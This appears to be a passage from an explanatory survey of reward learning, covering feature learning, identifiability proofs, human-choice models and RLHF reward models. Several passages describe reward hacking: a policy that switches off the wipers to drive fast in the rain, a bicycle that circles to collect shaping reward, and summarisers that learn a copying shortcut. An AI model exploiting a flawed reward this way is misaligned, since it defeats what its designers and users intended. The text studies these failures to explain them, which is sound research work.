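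Bayesian REX also put a weighted sum on top of learned features, but no one specified which features its network should learn. Here a person chooses the features, but the network can still learn the wrong one from the traces it is given. Suppose someone wants to teach fast × wet and gives only traces in which a fast car slows down in the rain. The network can fit every pair by learning "fast" alone. To learn the product, it also needs traces in which the rain stops while the speed stays the same, which are easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

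### Feature traces against deep IRL

Four traces from an expert teacher were enough for the table and laptop features. A feature that penalised being above either of two objects, and to a lesser extent passing between them, needed more traces. The researchers measured errors at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

They then compared FERL with deep maximum entropy IRL. In the first set of tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one of the known features equally, and gave the other no weight. FERL received up to ten traces and a push. Deep IRL received up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long as the traces, and could also use the known features.

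In the second set, the robot started with no features. FERL received up to ten traces for each of one, two or three features, plus as many demonstrations as features. Deep IRL received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

| Starting point | Feature teacher | Accuracy of the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | Expert, on the robot | FERL better with any amount of data |
| One feature missing | 12 novices, in a simulator | FERL better |
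| No features | Expert, on the robot | FERL better overall, though deep IRL eventually learned the one-feature reward well |
| No features | 12 novices, in a simulator | No significant difference |

In the tasks with a missing feature, deep IRL didn't improve steadily with more demonstrations, and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. FERL also produced better movements than deep IRL in those tasks. When the robot started with no features, the difference in movements was significant only after the researchers left out the one-feature task.

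Because of the pandemic, the novices had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, and several complained about it. They practised on one feature, then gave ten traces for each of three others. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to those of untrained networks. In both novice comparisons, deep IRL still used expert demonstrations from the real robot, so FERL's win with one missing feature is fairly impressive. When FERL had no features to start from, the errors in several taught features evidently added up and cancelled its advantage.

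All 12 novices had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who grabs a robot's arm may not know exactly what bothers her, and Bobu and colleagues note that she may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The true reward in every task was also a weighted sum of the features people were asked to teach. The experiments therefore show that teaching the right features saves data, but they don't test whether a weighted sum is the right way to combine them.

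### Adding a neural feature to a driver's reward

In FERL, the features come from one kind of input and the weights from another. Katz and colleagues learn both from the same comparisons. They start with four hand-coded driving features, for staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car, and add one computed by a neural network:

r(s) = w·φ_hand(s) + v·φ_net(s)

The result is still formally a weighted sum. But the network's feature can take almost any shape, so it can represent whatever the four features miss, as long as the network's inputs contain that information. Preference-Based Reward Repair uses the same structure, adding a neural correction to a written reward.

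Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions comparing pairs of simulated trajectories. The program chose the pairs using only the hand-coded features. For each question, it picked two plausible but different weight vectors and showed the best trajectory under each, so that both options looked like driving. This avoided the questions that would have been most informative in theory, one of which asked people to choose between crashing into another car repeatedly and leaving the road to drive backwards.

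Katz and colleagues trained the network on 70 of each person's answers and used the other 30 to select the best of 40 training runs. They then tested the reward on 75 further questions, the same for everyone. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. Adding more than one neural feature didn't help much.

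When the program used only the hand-coded features, these drivers ended up with very similar rewards, as Sadigh's participants had. With the extra feature, the best trajectories differed from driver to driver. All but one of these trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions, and the exception came from the same driver whose predictions hadn't improved.

People still had to choose the network's inputs. The first inputs included the distance between the cars but not which car was in front, so the learned feature had the same value whether a car was ahead of the other or behind it. Katz and colleagues then added an input based on whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and found that one driver preferred being in front.

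### Comparing a path with its neighbours

Mehta and Losey dropped the feature list. Their program needs little data because it makes many comparisons from each piece of feedback. It makes altered copies of a path that a person demonstrated by adding smooth random bends, then trains a neural network to give the original a higher reward than the copies, again with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Similarly, the corrected stretch should score higher than both the robot's original motion and bent copies of the correction. When a person ranks two of the robot's paths, the program uses only the ranking, since the better path may still be bad.

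The final reward is the average of three networks, and the program can ask about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree. The program finds the best path with a trajectory optimiser instead of reinforcement learning, so the arm doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

In the first simulation, 15 simulated people taught an arm to carry a cup close to a table or to avoid passing over a laptop. Each gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The method had significantly lower regret than three other methods that aren't given features, including AIRL. It did about as well as a method that was given all the relevant features and only had to learn their weights.

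Six pieces of feedback can therefore be enough for a network on simple tasks like these, which seems to conflict with deep IRL's poor results in the FERL experiments. The bent copies may explain part of the difference, because they train the network to rate small changes to the path as worse, which a demonstration alone doesn't do. Using them replaces an assumption about features with an assumption about people, which suits simulated teachers who know their reward and try to maximise it. If a person's hand shakes, the network learns that the shaky path is better than a smoother one nearby. The comparison with AIRL is also a little unfair, because AIRL had 50 demonstrations per task in its own experiments and only six here.

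### Features that only accompany good behaviour

A reward network that takes all the available input can miss fewer relevant features than a short list of features would, but it is also more prone to causal confusion, where it rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

Suppose the driver on the wet road uses the wipers exactly when the road is wet, and the network's input includes the wipers. Consider two rewards that both give +1 for driving fast. One adds −6 for driving fast on a wet road, and the other adds −6 for driving fast with the wipers on. Both assign the same probability to every comparison from this driver's trips, including any held out for testing. But a policy trained on the second reward can switch off the wipers in the rain and drive fast, collecting +1 per step under the learned reward and −5 under the true one.

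A larger test set from the same trips would not reveal the mistake. The researcher needs comparisons in which the wipers are off in the rain, and people rarely drive that way. The trained policy does, which is one reason to keep collecting comparisons of its current behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did. (Reward models for language models have a similar problem with the length and style of answers.)

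The robot experiments include milder cases. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to teach features to a network that received both the positions and the orientations of the robot's parts, because the two were correlated in the traces. They therefore gave the network only one or the other, depending on the feature. For their most complex feature, passing between two objects, the network learned the fine detail only when they reduced the input further. In each case, the network computed the feature, but a person who knew which inputs mattered had selected them by hand.

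The driving study may contain another case. The feature that Katz and colleagues learned for one driver was highest just to the left of the other car, and they interpreted this as a wish to keep up with traffic. But in every scenario the other car moved from the right lane to the middle one, so the left lane was always free. The same answers would fit a driver who just wants an empty lane. For some other drivers, the neural feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out.

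A short list of features partly protects against such mistakes, since a learner can't reward the state of the wipers if no feature records it. But the designer has to leave out the right features.

### Asking a language model for the list

A designer can now also have a language model produce the features from a task description, as *Asking Smarter Questions* allows. For the coffee cup, a model could plausibly suggest the distance to the laptop even if the description never mentions spills, because it is common knowledge that spilled coffee can damage a laptop. This would help with features that a designer forgets.

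It helps less with details specific to one person or one room. A description of the task won't include the fact that this owner dislikes having the arm pass behind her. A program also has to turn each suggestion into a number. "Distance to the laptop" is easy to compute if the robot knows where the laptop is. "Handles the cup carefully" is harder, because it could mean a low speed, a low acceleration or a level cup, and each choice gives a different reward. If the model picks speed and the owner meant a level cup, the weighted sum is wrong, just as it would be if a designer had made the same mistake.

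So a language model shifts the feature problem more than it solves it, because the reward can now contain only features the model suggested and was able to measure. But the tests for a missing feature don't depend on who wrote the list. If an owner's pushes keep producing a low β with the suggested features, the robot can still ask her for a trace.

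## Proofs about what reward learning can recover, from 2018

Even a learner with every relevant feature and unlimited data can infer the wrong reward, because two different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Ng and Russell noticed this problem in 2000. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine the reward, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant. Later researchers worked out which differences between rewards each kind of data can't reveal, and what happens when the learner is also wrong about how people choose.

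### Rewards that differ only by a potential

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a reinforcement learning algorithm towards a distant goal, but the algorithm can learn to collect these rewards without reaching the goal. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 3 extra points for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle earns more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. In a real experiment from 1998, which Klassen quotes, the learner rode in circles around its starting point.

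Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never does this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If γ = 0.9 and a path runs through states with potentials 0, 2 and 0, the first move gains 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 and the second gains 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. The second move comes one step later, so its −2 counts as −1.8 and the total is zero. On longer paths the additions cancel in the same way, until only the potential of the starting state is left. Every policy's value from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

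*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying by a positive number can make a bad policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

Potential shaping is useful to engineers, but it makes rewards harder to infer. For example, a driver at a junction can turn left or right. Either street takes one more step to drive along, and then the trip ends. Perhaps she dislikes turning right, and the turn has a reward of −1.8. Or perhaps she doesn't mind the turn, but the right-hand street has speed bumps, which give driving along it a reward of −2. Because the bumps come one step later, discounting reduces their effect on the value of turning right to −1.8. With β = 1, she turns left 86% of the time in both cases.

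These two rewards differ by exactly the shaping in the numerical example, with a potential of 2 for the right-hand street. We cannot tell them apart from trips through this junction, no matter how many we observe.

### What a short list of features settles

A neural network that can assign any reward to any state and action can represent a dislike of the turn, a dislike of the bumps, or any mixture of the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large this ambiguity is. They assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to a form of Boltzmann-rational choice. One can then pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward fits both those values and the observed policy:

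r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The two-lane road from the beginning has 2,000 states and three actions, so there are 6,000 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the three actions in a state must sum to 1, so a fully known policy supplies only 4,000 independent numbers. This leaves 2,000 unknowns, one per state, undetermined.

A linear reward with four features has only four unknowns. By the formula, two sets of weights produce the same policy only if their rewards differ by v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for some choice of v. Four features can rarely express such a difference, although a constant feature always can, so unlimited demonstrations usually determine the weights. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features doesn't change the problem significantly. This seems right for features that distinguish every state, but a short list of features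 removes most of the ambiguity.

Assuming that reward is linear in a chosen set of features may rule out the true reward along with the false ones. Suppose one learner's only feature is "turning right" and another's is "driving over bumps". At the junction, the first learns a weight of −1.8 and the second a weight of −2. Both fit the driver's behaviour perfectly, so a test for an unusually low β wouldn't detect the wrong feature. The designers determined which explanation each learner would reach when they chose its feature. Adversarial IRL with a state-only reward would also have to assign the penalty to the street, since it can't assign a reward to the turn.

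*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for the inverse reinforcement learning package EconIRL, states when known differences in reward between actions determine the feature weights. The weights are unique if and only if every combination of features changes with the action somewhere in the data. The feature "wet" fails this condition in the wet-road example because it is the same for every action, so its weight can't be determined.

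If no weighted sum matches the true differences, the estimate is only the closest one, and which one is closest depends on how the program weighs the errors. This is why the driver on the wet road seemed to dislike speed in a wet climate and to enjoy it in a dry one. According to EconIRL, a fit that is accurate for common situations can also fail when new conditions make rare situations common.

When a neural network represents the reward, even perfect knowledge of the reward wouldn't determine the network's parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Identifiability for networks therefore has to be defined in terms of the rewards they compute rather than their parameters.

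### A second environment or a second discount

Watching the driver in a different setting can show why she avoids the right turn. If roadworks divert right turns onto a street without bumps, a driver who dislikes the turn itself still goes left 86% of the time, while one who dislikes the bumps goes left half the time.

Changing the discount factor γ, which sets how much the driver cares about the future, also helps tell the two dislikes apart. With γ = 0.5, the bumps make turning right only 1 point worse, so a driver who dislikes them turns left 73% of the time. A driver who dislikes the turn still goes left 86% of the time. If she dislikes both, the logarithm of the odds of turning left is x + γy, where x is the penalty for the turn and y is the penalty for the bumps. Observing her choices under two discount factors gives two equations, which can be solved for x and y.

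Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors that separate the rewards in the same way, identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potentials. The reward remains ambiguous, even with data from both environments, if one potential in the first and another in the second could turn it into the same shaped reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for experts who share a reward, including experts in three different environments.

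The guarantee assumes perfect data, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the recovered reward. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.01y. An error of 0.01 in that difference becomes an error of 1 in y, which is half the true penalty for the bumps. The environments therefore need to differ substantially, while the person's reward has to stay the same in both. It is also easier to move a driver to another road than to change how much she discounts future rewards.

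A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As it approaches, there is less future left to influence her choices, so changes in her choices over time reveal which rewards are immediate. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, and algorithms that check whether a problem meets them.

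Cao and colleagues extended this analysis to uncertain outcomes. A chessboard illustrates one of their arguments. If a robot must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it alternates between white and black. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/0.9 = 1.11 from every black one never changes its behaviour, because it can't choose which colour it will be on at a given time. If the robot may also stand still on its starting square, this ambiguity disappears. If that square is a corner, the farthest square is 14 moves away, and by their theorem 15 steps are enough to identify a reward that doesn't change over time, provided the learner knows the final reward.

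### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the remaining ambiguity for many kinds of data. In each case they assume that the learner has unlimited data and knows how the person produces it. Their main results, leaving aside situations that can't occur, are:

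| Data | What can still differ between rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length, starting anywhere | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
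| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The same, the scale of the reward, and possibly more |

Clips reveal more than demonstrations because they can separate rewards that always occur together on a complete trip. A person could compare a clip that ends just after a right turn with one that ends just after a left turn. If she judges each clip by the rewards inside it, she prefers the left-turn clip 86% of the time when she dislikes the right turn and 50% of the time when she dislikes the bumps.

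Noisy answers are also more informative than error-free ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. A person who never errs prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these answers can't show whether the prize is more than 10, which it must be for the gamble to be worth taking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. Without mistakes, the person would have to be asked about the gambles themselves.

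The ambiguity about outcomes matters most when someone wants to reuse a reward. Suppose braking stops the car 80% of the time and makes it skid 20% of the time. Rewards of 1 for stopping and −4 for skidding average 0, and so do rewards of 25 and −100, so demonstrations on this road can't distinguish the two pairs. On an icy road where half the attempts end in a skid, the averages are −1.5 and −37.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data can have any average under the new ones.

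That theorem requires a reward that can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Restricting the class of rewards can avoid the problem. If "skidding" is the only feature in this example and braking has an average reward of 0, the weight on skidding must be 0. Whether the reward depends only on skidding is again a question about the features. Most of these ambiguities don't matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy in the original environment. The main exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, which, as the gamble shows, may not determine what to do when outcomes are uncertain.

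### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely choose exactly as these theorems assume. Skalse and Abate studied this mismatch in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Later work includes *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which analyses both problems together.

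Misjudging the size of β does not harm planning, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

A mistaken discount factor is worse. If the driver at the junction dislikes the bumps and has γ = 0.9, but the learner assumes γ = 0.5, it infers from the same choices that the penalty for bumps is 3.6 instead of 2. It would then take an alternative street with a penalty of 3 to spare her the bumpy street, whose actual penalty is 2.

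People also make mistakes in consistent directions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point to framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudgement of small probabilities. The random errors in Boltzmann-rational choice can't represent any of these. If a driver treats a 1% chance of a crash as if it were 5%, a learner that assumes she knows the odds will infer that she minds crashes five times as much as she does. A more flexible reward function doesn't correct this error and may hide it, as it can hide a missing feature.

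### Reward or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from her mistakes, even if one tries to learn both together. A driver with β = 1 and a reward of −5 for speeding in the rain rarely does it. A driver with β = −1 and a reward of +5 does it just as rarely, because she loves speeding in the rain but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The formula for Boltzmann-rational choice uses only β times the reward, which is −5 for both drivers, so it gives them the same probabilities.

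None of the remedies so far helps. This contrary driver would behave like the ordinary one in a second environment too. Assuming that reward is linear doesn't rule the driver out either, because if the weights w are among the candidates, −w usually is as well.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that even preferring simpler explanations can't rule out implausible ones that fit the behaviour equally well. In the driver's case, this is because adding two minus signs makes an explanation hardly any more complicated.

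The best reply is that nobody has to infer preferences from behaviour alone. The methods in the earlier sections assume that β isn't negative, which excludes the contrary driver. No demonstration could establish this assumption about people, but it's very plausible. The argument shows that learners need such assumptions, but not how strong they have to be.

The assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out a reward function with the opposite sign, but not to identify which of a person's smaller oddities are mistakes. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a program could learn people's biases from data alongside their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the program would still need some limit on the errors it considers. They suggest "resource rationality", the idea that people decide about as well as their limited time and mental effort allow.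 A chess player who walks into a forced loss eight moves deep probably didn't see it, whereas one who leaves a queen under attack by a pawn for several turns may be losing on purpose. Telling these cases apart requires a theory of what people find difficult, so the designer still has to supply some knowledge about people.

### Clips judged by their mistakes

Reward learning from comparisons usually assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues question this. If a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, a two-step clip of the van driving towards the destination and one of it driving directly away both have a total reward of −2. The usual model therefore predicts that people will have no preference between them.

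Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, the value lost through bad decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state if the van behaves optimally from then on. If the destination is ten steps away, V*(start) = −10. The clip that moves towards it ends at −8, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The other ends at −12, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Putting regret in place of reward in the Bradley–Terry model, with the sign reversed, gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the clip moving towards the destination. When outcomes are uncertain, they define regret so that luck doesn't count. A winning lottery ticket can still have been a bad purchase.

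The researchers tested this with people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van on a grid where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
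|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the model that uses the sum of rewards. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, but the regret model improves on guessing by nearly twice as much. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's answers also depended on where the clips started and ended, as the regret model predicts.

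Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers. Both models always led to near-optimal driving when trained on 181 or more preferences. With between 18 and 91, the regret model did so more often than the model that sums rewards. The training data included extra comparisons that the researchers had collected to help the model that sums rewards. Without them, that model had done worse than a van moving at random.

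If people judge by regret, comparisons of clips lose some of the advantage shown in the table of ambiguities. The driver at the junction would prefer the clip of the left turn 86% of the time whether she disliked the right turn or the bumps, because turning right is an equally bad decision in both cases. A flexible network trained on the assumption that she sums rewards would always attribute her preference to a dislike of the right turn, and would keep avoiding that turn after the roadworks ended.

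Knox and colleagues nevertheless prove that regret identifies the reward while the sum of rewards sometimes doesn't. Their result is compatible with that of Skalse and colleagues because the two papers use different criteria and comparisons. Knox and colleagues count a reward as identified if it has the same optimal policies as the true one, so potential shaping doesn't matter. They also compare only clips of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward of every step then raises both sums equally and doesn't change which clip is preferred, but it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the van would avoid its destination forever. Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, which would reveal the added constant.

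The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in a task they don't know well. The participants had also just been taught the reward, on a single small grid, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people judge behaviour when they are still working out what they want.

Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V* changes whenever the learner changes its candidate reward. Knox and colleagues' main algorithm avoids replanning by assuming a linear reward. It stores the feature expectations of a set of policies from every state, multiplies them by the current weights, and takes a smooth maximum of the results to estimate V*. Abbeel and Ng had used the same factorisation in 2004.

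Researchers can keep the usual model and avoid the disagreement by using clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided each action's outcome is certain. The two models then make identical predictions, but people have to watch whole attempts.

### Tasks that need a memory

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

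In a small example, a driver reaches two junctions and should turn the same way at both, whether left or right. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second, including any discounting. The acceptable routes have totals of L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones have totals of L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair of totals adds up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

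A neural network doesn't help if its only input is the current junction, because it still has to produce the same four numbers. The diner who wanted pizza one day and steak the next had preferences of this kind.

The reply is to include past events in the state. If the state includes the direction of the first turn, the reward at the second junction can depend on it, and a suitable reward is easy to write. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention temporal logics and "reward machines", which keep track of the relevant stages of a task. This works well when a designer knows what the reward should depend on, and choosing which past events to include is much like choosing features. The state could instead include the whole history, but that soon requires many states, since ten left-or-right turns already have 1,024 possible histories.

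### Options that people can't rank

Linear and neural rewards both give each outcome a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's values often don't work this way. A reward function requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or considers them equally good. But people may have values that they can't measure on a common scale.

For example, someone may be unable to rank a job near her ageing parents against one that she would find more interesting. A raise of $100 a year in one of them probably wouldn't settle the matter, though it would if the jobs were equally good. A single number for each job can't represent this, because if the two numbers were equal, any increase in one would break the tie.

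The usual ways of collecting comparisons make it hard to see when a person's preferences are incomplete. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people said they couldn't compare, and Knox and colleagues excluded answers of "can't tell". This is reasonable when the clips are merely confusing, but it also removes the answers that would show incomplete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or fairness, in ways that can change with the context. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for each part.

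A defender of scalar rewards can answer that a machine eventually has to act, and that any choice it makes is in effect a trade-off. Writing the trade-off as a reward function at least lets people examine it. Noisy choice also makes the job example hard to test, since a model that predicts a 50% choice before the raise and 50.1% after it would fit nearly any data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Placing a dish in a rack is presumably one of these. The objection is stronger against using a single reward for a general assistant.

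A learner can also keep several numbers and delay combining them. If it has a set of acceptable weight vectors and prefers one option only when that option scores higher under every vector, it can leave the two jobs unranked even after the raise. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) proposes using comparisons to learn a reward with several components and a range of possible weights. This removes the need for one fixed trade-off, but the method is still linear because it assumes that a weighted sum of the components governs each comparison. The paper's proofs are only sketches.

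## Reward models for language models, from 2019

A designer can list plausible features for a car or a robot arm, but would struggle to list them for a good summary of a news article. Word count and the share of copied phrases are easy to compute, but they leave out most of what makes a summary accurate and useful. From 2019, researchers took the features from a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To predict well, it has to represent much of what a text means, and a reward model reuses those representations.

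### One number after the last token

The usual reward model is a language model with a different final layer. The network reads a prompt and an answer and computes a vector for each token, based on all the text up to that point. An ordinary language model would use the last vector to predict the next token. A reward model takes a weighted sum of its entries:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h(x, y) is the vector at the last token and b is a constant. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The constant cancels in every comparison, so its value is arbitrary.

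This design is still in use. *CRISP* (2026) adds a layer with random weights to two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, then trains the whole network. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the same layer could produce a number after every token, but the standard recipe keeps only the last one. The model therefore scores the answer as a whole, whereas the network of Christiano and colleagues added up rewards over the course of a clip. This means a mistake in the first sentence can change how the rest of the answer affects the score.

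### Linear in features that nobody chose

The formula looks like the linear rewards of 2000 with h in place of φ, but it restricts the reward much less, because the layers below the last one can compute any interaction the reward needs, including fast × wet. If one entry of h equalled the true reward, a weight of 1 on that entry and 0 on the others would be enough. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this design on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In the small version they released, h has 768 entries, so the last layer has 768 weights, out of 124 million parameters in the whole network.

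As with indicator features, calling the reward linear means little unless something limits the features. Here, the network's design and what it has learned limit them. No one knows what most of the 768 features measure, and they change during training, unlike the frozen features of Bayesian REX.

### Sentiment, summaries and instructions

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text. They trained the reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, which is now the policy. To stop it from drifting into strange text that the reward model happened to like, they subtracted a penalty:

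R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy and π_ref is the original model. In this formula β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with how reliably a person chooses. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, that answer loses 2.3β. On average the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref.

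Raters preferred text from the model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Training with 20,000 labels made almost no difference.

Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 labels the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant opening material. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying, and some labellers apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model may have learned the same shortcut. The labels were also noisy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 46% of the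 time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The reward for a summary was the reward model's log odds that it was the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, using prompts that users had submitted to OpenAI, to produce the InstructGPT models. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT was trained with it too.

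### What the theory promises with frozen features

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make this setting simple enough to analyse by freezing the features. They remove the last layer of a language model, treat the rest as a fixed feature map φ, and assume that the true reward is w·φ. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT also trained the layers below the last one.

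Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons, and fit the weights ŵ by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of [(ŵ − w)·(φ(A) − φ(B))]² ≤ C × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ n

where the average runs over the pairs A and B that people compared. The left side is the squared error in the predicted difference in reward. Four times as many comparisons cut the bound to a quarter, however many possible answers there are. The constant C is less pleasant, because it grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows. When one answer is far better than another, people almost always pick it, and their choices then say little about how much better it is.

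The bound covers only the kinds of difference between answers that people were asked about. A policy that picks the answer with the highest learned reward can perform very badly when answers differ in other ways, as Zhu and colleagues prove with a small example. The example has four answers and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. People compare A with B thousands of times, and B with C once.

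| Answer | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B is worse than C, but it has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to its upper limit, here about 1.36. The greedy policy then picks A and loses one point compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because A and B have the same first feature. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n.

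A pessimistic policy considers every set of weights reasonably compatible with the data and scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. One comparison can't rule out a first weight of −1, so A and B both look bad. After 10,000 comparisons of A with B, the standard error of the second weight is about 0.02. Two standard errors below 0.1 is 0.06, which is still above C's 0, so the policy correctly picks D. After 100 comparisons, the same calculation gives −0.3, so the policy picks C, the safe choice, and loses only 0.1.

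As in inverse reward design, the cautious choice depends on which feature vector is treated as zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common one in the data.

If the features are trained too, the bound gains a term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change. This term is zero for a linear reward, but for a network it doesn't shrink as n grows, so past some point more data stops improving the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the term, but they show that with infinite data the true parameters still minimise the loss. The problem therefore lies more in the theory than in networks themselves.

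### Whether the Bradley–Terry model is needed

The Bradley–Terry model came from ranking competitors who meet many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this setting with reward modelling. It cites a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, so each model gets a reliable score of its own. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to predict the answer's score from its features, using what it has learned from other answers.

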